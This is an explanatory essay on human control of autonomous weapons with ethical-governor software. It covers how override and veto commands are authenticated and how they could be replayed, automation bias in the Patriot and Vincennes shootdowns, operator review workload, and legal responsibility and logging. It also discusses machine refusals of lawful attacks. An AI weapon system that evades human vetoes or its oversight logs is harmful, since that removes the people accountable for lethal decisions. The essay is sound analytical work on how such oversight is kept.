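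Software can propose targets faster than analysts can check them. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. If it proposed 1,000 fixed targets and an analyst needed 20 minutes to check each one against recent images, the checks would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. A large armed force could assign that many analysts to check buildings, which stay where they are. Checking a lorry that will have left in ten minutes is much harder, and a force that cannot check such targets in time should limit how many the software proposes.

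### Reviewing the rules

Validating a rule means checking that the code gives the results the law requires. A lawyer and an engineer can start by comparing each constraint's full description with its logical form, which would reveal mismatches like the one in the cemetery rule.

The cemetery rule also has a less obvious flaw. Its prohibition applies only if the system has identified the target and the target is near a landmark, so it does not apply when the system is too uncertain to identify the target. The published algorithm is still safe because it checks identification separately before it considers any rule. But an engineer who later moved or deleted that check could weaken the protection of landmarks without changing the rule itself.

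Besides reading the code, reviewers therefore need test cases whose answers lawyers have agreed on in advance. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are particularly useful. For example, two attacks with the same civilian harm but different military advantage would expose the reversed formula in the 2023 Dutch model. Two teams could also encode the same rule separately and examine every scene on which their versions disagree, though this won't catch a misreading of the law that both teams share.

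Mission rules are harder to review because staff may write them only hours before an attack. Lawyers and engineers could approve a set of templates in peacetime. Staff would then fill in only the area, the time and the type of target, and software could reject unacceptable values, such as a kill zone that covers a whole city.

### Authenticating commands

Someone who forged A could release an attack that the governor had refused, so the weapon must verify who sent each command. A digital signature lets the weapon check that the command came from someone who holds the right secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. A two-key release needs signatures from two people, neither of whom can use the other's key.

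A signature alone does not stop an enemy from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. Each command therefore needs a number that the weapon accepts only once, a time limit, and the identity of the attack it applies to. Numbers also help when messages arrive out of order. If an officer sends A as message 41 and then V as message 42, but jamming delays A, a weapon that obeyed whichever command arrived last would fire. Under the earlier rule that V stays in force until someone withdraws it, the weapon holds fire. The command that withdraws V needs at least as much protection as A, because an enemy who replayed it would remove the human veto.

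If the weapon obeys every stop command without checking the sender, an enemy can halt all attacks with a cheap transmitter. If it ignores any stop command with a damaged signature, it may ignore a real warning about a school bus. It could instead hold fire briefly while it requests confirmation, though the enemy could still cause delays. A weapon defending a ship might have only a fraction of a second for this, while a drone hunting lorries could wait a minute.

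Authentication establishes who sent a message, but not whether it is true. A commander with a valid key may correct the governor's facts using a week-old photograph, so his corrections should expire like any other record.

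## Whether people can use an override in time and with good judgement

Authentication can establish that a veto came from the right officer, but it doesn't help the officer decide whether to send one. That decision requires enough time before the weapon fires, information from a source other than the machine's, knowledge of where the machine tends to go wrong, and freedom to disagree with it. Official inquiries into air-defence disasters in 1988 and 2003 describe crews who had the power to hold fire but lacked several of these.

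### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, such as a recommendation to attack a bus that the software has labelled a tank. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, if the component permits an attack on an unmarked clinic, a supervisor may not veto it because he saw no warning.

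Some people who follow a machine's bad advice never look at the evidence against it, while others see the evidence and follow the advice anyway. More time may help the first group, but the second may need better training, or commanders who accept disagreement.

Making a machine more reliable does not necessarily reduce these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more of them when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

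The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An operator with this tendency could dismiss an ethics component's sound refusal and send A. False alarms probably encourage it. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, a third of the governor's refusals were mistakes, and an operator who saw that many mistakes might well stop reading the refusals.

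### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery fired and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. They followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

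The crew had little to check the classification against. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The software's criteria for a hostile missile covered types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

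Another battery later shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces both incidents to decisions the Army and its contractors had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix the fault and training did not cover it. Crews rehearsed routines in a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question", and inexperienced people often held key positions. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that, after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

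Mistaken shootdowns were rare per flight but made up a large share of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, so the two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights. But American batteries engaged only 11 targets, so 18 per cent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile among the 11, so that label was wrong the one time a crew acted on it. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

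An ethics component that relied on Patriot's classification would probably not have saved the Tornado. The blackboard would have listed an approaching missile, and firing at a missile is not prohibited. A stricter component could have blocked the launch because the battery had no link to headquarters and lacked some of the identification codes. But if operators could not override that block, the battery could not have defended itself until the missing equipment arrived.

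### The USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with about 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil airway and transmitting a code that civilian aircraft use, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter in a dive.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs how this happened. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator selected the airliner on his equipment to read its transponder, but the area he was listening to stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The equipment probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he reported the airliner as an F-14.

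Later, when the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was losing altitude, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the display directly in front of him. One officer had suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else challenged the identification.

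Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his ship's guns out of action. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude in real time. He also knew that Iraq had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a dive affected the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought they may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings. The investigating officer thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data.

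Kahn and colleagues treat the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as a case of algorithm aversion, and write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The official inquiry contradicts this. Crowe points out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that the Navy left that judgement to people. Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code, so the crew neglected evidence rather than rejecting a recommendation.

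A component that read those data directly might have blocked the launch if it had a rule against firing on aircraft that climb along a civil airway with a civilian code. Flight 655 would have survived if that block had been final. But Rogers believed that an F-14 was about to attack his ship, so he probably would have overridden the block if he could.

But an attacker could exploit such a rule. Airways covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and Crowe noted that a hostile pilot might transmit a civilian code or none. A final refusal could then have led to the loss of the ship. A warning limited to "target is climbing" would have been a smaller intervention, and it would have contradicted the false reports when, on Crist's account, they mattered most.

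### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the identification problem. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

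People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, this measure counts every change, including a change from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given about 50 per cent.

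Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. For comparison, they took 702 people from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer:

| Outcome, as a share of rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
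|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row suggests that the cadets were much less prone to automation bias than the civilians. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates the rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have counted nearly every round with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so they should have received it about 524 times. The study counts 516 rounds. If these include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept his answer would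 count as having rejected it. The true rate at which people dismissed sound advice is probably much lower than 44 per cent.

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the matched civilians, and they followed bad advice less often even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. These results count against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that military personnel would have no particular advantage at this task, which partly justified their use of the public. The civilian figures therefore do not apply directly to trained crews.

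The cadets' figures don't either. Cadets are not experienced officers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Real crews may also be more biased because their systems are usually right, whereas about half of the experiment's advice was wrong. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it had taught them to trust the machine.

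The biggest gap in the evidence on vetoes is that the experiments tested only errors of commission. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the results do not show how often a supervisor would notice an unlawful attack when the component gave no warning.

### Thirty seconds per decision

If one operator supervised 20 weapons and each proposed an attack every ten minutes, he would receive 120 proposals an hour, or one every 30 seconds on average. He would have 30 seconds for each only if they arrived at regular intervals and he never paused.

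In practice, some will arrive together. If they arrive at random and every review takes *s* seconds, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before he starts on a proposal:

average wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u)), where u = s / 30 is the share of his time that reviews take up

| Time per review | Share of his time | Average wait before he looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33% | 2.5 seconds |
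| 20 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 83% | About 1 minute |
| 28 seconds | 93% | More than 3 minutes |
| 30 seconds or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

An operator who takes 28 seconds per review is just fast enough on average, but the picture of a street may be three minutes old by the time he looks at it.

If a careful review takes a minute, he can complete only 60 of the 120 in an hour. If every attack needs a new A, the other 60 do not happen, and the force may lose many lawful attacks. If the weapons fire unless he sends V, the other 60 go ahead without review. Two operators could just keep up, and three would have spare time for busy periods.

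A machine-ethics component could reduce the operator's workload by sending him only its refusals. In the earlier example, the governor refused 135 of 1,000 attacks. At that rate, the operator would see about 16 refusals an hour and have almost four minutes for each. This would make A easier to use well, because he could correct many false refusals, but it would do little for V, because he would not see the attacks that the component had wrongly allowed.

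Good judgement depends on more than the time spent on each target. Early reports claimed that Israeli personnel had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, software that searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect, and attribute the controversial results to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. If that is right, the most important human decision was how much confidence to require, and spending longer on each name might have changed little.

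### Reasons, delays and second reviewers

A warning is more useful if it gives a reason that the operator can check. An operator who sees only "attack refused" may have to guess whether the software has failed, but if the warning reads "the aircraft is climbing", he can check the altitude display. Crowe recommended separating crucial information from the rest on Aegis displays and considering whether the large screens could show if an aircraft was climbing or descending.

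Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that this could happen when explanations were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. The review found that the best designs make people question the output and verify it independently, so a dated photograph of the building would probably help more than a certainty score or a long paragraph.

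The operator could also give his own answer before he sees the machine's. Participants in both experiments did this, which may have made them less likely to follow bad advice. A weapon that proposes a target has already drawn the operator's attention to it, but it could show him the vehicle without the label "tank" and prompt him to identify it.

A delay helps only if better information arrives and someone uses it. A forced delay might have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would probably have corrected the classification. Against a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew. Rogers had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off until it was about 10 miles away, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. The extra time did not help, because he received the false report that the aircraft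 was diving.

The two-key rule for releasing a refused attack adds a second reviewer. Rogers also asked the commander of his task force for approval before firing. The commander agreed, but he relied on the *Vincennes*'s report of an F-14. The captain of another American ship, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft independently and judged that it was no threat to his ship. He based this partly on how far away it would pass, so his judgement did not fully apply to the *Vincennes*. Still, a reviewer with independent radar data could have caught the mistake about altitude.

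Organisations can also train people to use such checks. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's practices for Patriot with the Navy's for Aegis, and concludes that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, although accidents can still happen when people are under stress.

### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a friendly-fire incident in August 2009. Ray Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. One had a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly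 blinded the other. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his.

Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use the surrounding situation to work out which. He thinks software only compares the scene with patterns it has learned. But he also thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented his mistake.

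His argument is stronger in the case of the child than in the case of the ridge. Someone who has watched a village all morning may know that children play at that spot, and may choose to wait even if the software is confident. On the ridge, human judgement failed. The three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, because tired men who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy when something moves. Warnings of a possible attack over the holiday weekend misled the crew of the *Vincennes* in much the same way.

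Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace, and describes the sky as predictable. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases weaken that distinction, because both happened in the air, where friendly or civilian traffic greatly outnumbered real attackers. Objects at high altitude are easier to detect but not necessarily easier to identify.

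Ramos lacked a source of information that did not depend on anyone's belief that the enemy was near, such as a live map of every Ranger's position. A component with that map could have refused the shot and shown him that his own men were in the line of fire. He would still have had to decide whether to believe the map or his snipers, but he would have had a reason to radio the other Rangers first.

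## Who is responsible after an override, a refusal or an error

Ramos could say at once that the decision to fire was his, because he had given the order. If an autonomous weapon had wounded the two Rangers, it would have been harder to say whose decision it was. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be blamed in such cases.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who has control. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines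 a Mars rover that learns from its own video which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm but could not know what the rover would learn on Mars, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war crimes. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

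- The programmers are not at fault if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. As it learns, they also lose the ability to predict what it will do, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commander accepts a risk when he sends the weapon, as he does when he orders artillery fire. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it would be unfair to punish him for its choice.
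- The machine could be guilty only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires real suffering. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to take the blame. He also holds that respect for the enemy requires someone to be answerable for each death, and that using a weapon is unethical if nobody can be.

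Neither argument fits a weapon with an ethical governor very well. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons. Matthias, whom Arkin and colleagues quote on this point, sees less difficulty with explicit rules because people can read and correct them. Arkin and colleagues' design lets one component revise the rules between missions, but operators must see the changes before the next mission, and the rules stay fixed during it. The software that tells tanks from buses is harder to check because it is usually a neural network, and people can't look inside one to see what it has learned or failed to learn. A responsibility gap is therefore more likely to come from the information the governor receives than from its rules.

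The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, because it covers only errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. Testers can measure how often a network mistakes a bus for a tank. Matthias replies that statistics do not rule out a particular error, so they do not settle who is responsible for it. But courts punish a driver who overtakes on a blind bend for taking the risk, even though he can't predict which car he will meet. In an earlier example, half the objects that a sensor flagged were not military objectives. A commander who knew that and released the weapon anyway could hardly call the result unforeseeable.

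### What a signature can do

Arkin and colleagues answer Sparrow by having people accept responsibility explicitly, through the responsibility advisor's screens and signatures. They want it to be clear who is responsible when someone overrides the governor, and when the robot does wrong because a rule was deficient or someone misapplied it. They concede that expecting the advisor to solve every such problem would be naive.

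Signed acceptance of responsibility works best for overrides. Someone who sends A has seen why the governor refused, could have left the refusal in place, and has chosen to attack. He would be responsible even if he had signed nothing, so the signature only makes his responsibility easier to prove. It is a much weaker basis for responsibility when a weapon mistakes an ambulance for an army truck in a way that no test had revealed. The signature shows that the operator sent the weapon, but signing did not give him the knowledge or control he needed to prevent the mistake.

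Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person can become responsible for a machine's future actions by agreeing to be. The person would accept this responsibility as a condition of holding a prestigious office, even if nothing else connected him to those actions. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend doesn't, and a minister may resign over a mistake by an official she has never met.

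A promise to accept responsibility for a weapon can create a duty to explain, compensate or resign, but it can't create criminal guilt, because the prosecution must still prove what the accused knew or intended. The promise is fair only if the person could have refused the office and the office comes with real power. A general who accepts responsibility for a weapon can withdraw it from service, but a corporal at a console would get the blame without having that power.

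### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes he neither committed nor ordered. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their command, to suppress and report them where necessary, and to make sure subordinates know their obligations. Under Article 86(2), a superior is responsible if he knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. According to the ICRC, customary law applies the doctrine in civil wars too.

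Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, goes further for military commanders. It covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control if he "should have known" about them. Suppose a colonel's operators keep overriding correct refusals in order to bomb houses. If a report of this lies unread on his desk, he had the information that Article 86 requires. Article 28 may still apply to him if no report exists because he never asked for one. The United States, Russia and Israel are not parties to the Rome Statute, so for their commanders much depends on national law. *Command responsibility and failure to act*, from the ICRC, states that every country has a duty to make such failures punishable.

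Under the doctrine of command responsibility, the operators of an autonomous weapon can be a commander's subordinates, but Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, argues that the weapon itself cannot. A commander has to teach subordinates the law and punish them if they break it, and neither makes sense for a machine. The doctrine also requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, which a weapon cannot do because it has no intent. Kgomosotho would instead hold operators, programmers and decision-makers directly responsible for their own conduct. This is persuasive. If a component wrongly permits an attack on a school, there is no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander could answer for, so prosecutors should examine the decision to use the weapon there.

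### Miller's measure of human control

Command responsibility may still help to define how much control people need. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, published in 2021 when he was a US Army lawyer, proposes that meaningful human control should mean whatever control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger, but they do control the operation as a whole. He derives three requirements for the design of an autonomous weapon:

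- Commanders can understand what it can and can't do, and can explain this to their forces.
- They can limit at least where and when it operates.
- They can investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

The human control required depends on the weapon and where it is used. Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander might confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, at hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Nearer a town, she might also need to mark areas where it must not fire. If it can't reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a human would have to supervise it or approve its targets. She would also have to decide beforehand whether it should keep operating if jamming cut off its communications.

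Miller's standard is more definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is closest to the third position on override, since limits set before release may be enough to meet it. Kgomosotho's objection does not defeat it, because a designer can ask what a responsible commander needs without treating the weapon as her subordinate. Miller's argument is weaker where he cites Article 86(2) to show that the commander may be criminally liable for the weapon's improper use of force, because that article concerns breaches by subordinates.

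He accepts that a weapon may do something unforeseeable, for which no commander is liable, and compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. But he argues that this can happen only once. After the first accident, commanders must have the cause investigated, and they may be liable if they keep using the weapon without dealing with the risk.

Responsibility for a later error depends on how investigators describe the first one. Suppose a weapon mistakes a snow-covered bus for a tank, and a month later does the same with a combine harvester. The manufacturer may call the second mistake new. A stricter investigator would say that everyone knew after the first accident that the weapon confused large civilian vehicles with tanks. A hundred weapons running the same software could also make the same mistake in one night, before anyone had examined the first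 case.

### The responsibility of the state

A state may have to answer for an attack even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to identify a guilty officer first. This solves part of Sparrow's problem, because the victims' families can hold the state to account even when punishing a commander would be unfair.

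A state is responsible only if there was a violation. If its force took every feasible precaution and killed civilians through an honest, reasonable mistake, the state may have broken no rule. Enforcement is also weak because states rarely agree to be judged by anyone else. The ICRC notes that a violation concerns other states as well as the injured one, but those states may be reluctant to confront a powerful ally.

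State responsibility suits failures in which many people each did a little wrong. The strike on the school in Minab was apparently one of these, and it may be impossible to prove that anyone who missed or dismissed the signs that the data was old committed a crime. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) includes an essay by Patrick Taylor Smith that proposes collective responsibility as a way to deal with this "problem of many hands". A state that accepts responsibility should also find out which of its procedures failed, because otherwise the institution may pay without anyone inside it changing anything.

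### Six cases

In the table, "mental element" means what a person must have known, intended or neglected before a court or a military superior could punish them.

| What happened | Who could be answerable | Mental element | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released an attack that the component had rightly refused | Those who authorised it, and a superior who tolerated such releases | Intent and knowledge of the facts; for the superior, that he knew or should have known | The reasons on their screens, the information they relied on, and who sent A and when |
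| An operator vetoed a lawful attack | The operator, but only under military discipline | Deliberate disobedience or negligence | What he saw, his orders, and the reason he gave |
| The component permitted an unlawful attack | Whoever released the weapon there, a supervisor who noticed the error, or officials who approved the weapon | Knowledge of the danger, or sometimes recklessness; negligence for discipline | Sensor images, certainty, threshold, earlier test results, and what the supervisor could see |
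| The component refused a lawful attack | Designers or planners, rarely for a crime | Negligence | The reason for the refusal, attempts to correct it, and the other weapons available |
| The code did not match the legal rule | The lawyer and engineer who approved it, and anyone who ignored a reported fault | Usually negligence; knowledge after a report | The legal text, the code, its version, the test cases and the names of the approvers |
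| The attack relied on stale data | Whoever had to check the record, and whoever dismissed a warning | Negligence, or knowledge that nobody had checked | The record's date and source, each warning, and who dismissed it |

Few of these cases would lead to a war-crimes trial. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians. Militaries more often handle carelessness through discipline. The US military disciplined 16 people after its 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, but did not treat the strike as a war crime because it concluded that they had not known the building was a hospital.

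An override produces better evidence than any other case. Suppose the component refuses because its map marks a clinic, two officers override it by sending A, and the building turns out to be a clinic. The log shows that both saw the word "clinic", so they can't claim they weren't warned. They can still claim they didn't believe the warning. If many earlier refusals had been mistakes, they might honestly have expected another. Their claim is stronger if the log shows that they opened a photograph from that morning, and much weaker if they sent A after four seconds. If the building had been a rocket store, the same log would help clear them.

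A wrong veto should be treated more leniently. If an operator stops a strike on a rocket launcher because he thinks he sees a child, and the launcher then kills twelve people in a town, he has made a terrible mistake but has not broken IHL, which did not oblige him to attack. A force that punished honest vetoes would teach its operators to hesitate before stopping an unlawful attack. A false refusal by the weapon can lead to as many deaths, but nobody in the field chose it, so the inquiry should look at why the town's defence depended on one weapon.

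The person who uses a weapon may be unable to see a fault in its code. A commander who relied on the reversed proportionality formula in the 2023 Dutch model would see a permit signal and have no reason to doubt it. In Arkin's design, the people who wrote and translated the rule have accepted responsibility for it, but an engineer who makes an honest mistake will rarely have the intent that a crime requires. The state, which must review new weapons, is likely to bear most of the responsibility.

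### What a useful log records

The law judges attackers on the information they had at the time, so investigators need a log from which they can reconstruct it. The log must copy the contents of the governor's blackboard for each proposed attack, because the next proposal overwrites them. It should also keep the sensor images, the versions of the software and rules, every A and V, what each person's screen displayed and for how long, and whether the weapon had a working link.

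With this record, investigators can run the same version of the governor on the same statements and check that they get the same G. They can then change one statement, such as "the target is a military base", and see whether the result changes. Rerunning a neural network reproduces its label but doesn't show the reason for it. Miller thinks people must be able to review the basis for an AI system's actions, because otherwise commanders will have to heavily restrict a weapon or stop using it after an unexplained error.

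A log of overrides would be misleading unless it also recorded the refusals that operators accepted. Suppose two operators each override 30 refusals in a month, but one received 32 refusals and the other 300. The first overrode 94 per cent of them and the second 10 per cent. The first operator may be ignoring the component altogether, but with so few cases an investigator should also check whether the refusals were sound. The log must also include attacks that the component permitted and nobody reviewed, because an attack permitted in error may leave no record of a human decision.

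Some weapons, such as loitering munitions, destroy their logs when they explode, so the record survives only if the weapon transmits a copy first. Jamming may block that transmission as well as an override command, so investigators would know least about the attacks that nobody could have stopped. A force could require weapons that fly without contact to return with their logs or to eject a small recorder before impact. It should also keep copies outside the unit that used the weapon, so that the people under investigation can't alter the only copy.

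### The moral crumple zone

An override button can make an operator look more responsible than he is. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human may absorb the blame even if he had little control over the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from misleading readings, concluded that there was too much, and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

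The accident supports both sides of the dispute over override. If the operators had been unable to shut off the pumps, the plant might have escaped serious damage, which supports a final refusal. But the operators had bad information from the plant, so the fact that they overrode a correct machine does not establish how much blame they deserve. Two officers who send A because both their screens show last month's photograph would be in a similar position.

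The veto exposes an operator to even more blame, because it can make him answerable for every attack he fails to stop. The operator in the earlier example, who had 20 weapons, had time to review only half of the attacks they proposed. If an attack he didn't review hits a school, the log will record that he had a veto and did not use it.

An operator who fails to stop a mistaken attack should take the blame only if he had time to look, the authority to stop it, and information that could have revealed the mistake. Otherwise, investigators should look at whoever gave one person so many weapons to supervise. The problem remains even when a human is in charge of each attack. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether he is responsible if the software behind it is wrong. Automation bias makes the pilot more likely to err, but a military that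 trained him to trust the display shares the responsibility.

An officer who understands a refusal and ignores it is still responsible. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects to inquiries that examine only the operators and not the people who designed the controls and ran the plant.

### Ninety seconds to authorise a strike

Soldiers may have to work out these responsibilities before official doctrine covers them. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives an AI-generated target from an allied force. The system's confidence is 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The commander doesn't know the people who built the case against the target, and he has to ask whether he is working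 to their standard or Australia's. He remains answerable under Australian law even if an ally owns the software.

The article finds no published Australian standard for this situation and suggests five procedures that units could try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and a flag for the source of the data. The commander acknowledges each one aloud.
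- Staff mark recommendations whose data come from a partner or an unknown source, or whose model has recently changed. The mark does not stop the strike, but it changes what they must record and review.
- A second person must approve a strike above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five scripted questions, the first of which is whether the unit's own evidence shows a lawful target without the AI.
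- After the strike, the unit records the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target, and any flag on the training data.

These procedures are for AI that recommends targets, but most would also suit a decision to send A. The legal officer's first question is probably the most useful, because answering it requires evidence that does not depend on the machine. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. If the unit has no evidence of its own, it will often have to answer that it does not know, and the commander should then refuse unless he can get more time.

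The proposed record could also create a crumple zone, because it would show that the commander had acknowledged the confidence score and the source of the data even if he had no means of checking either. Units could reduce this risk by also recording how much time he had, which checks he asked for but could not get, and every strike he declined. The article tells its readers that they can decline a strike, and a record of declined strikes would show whether commanders do.
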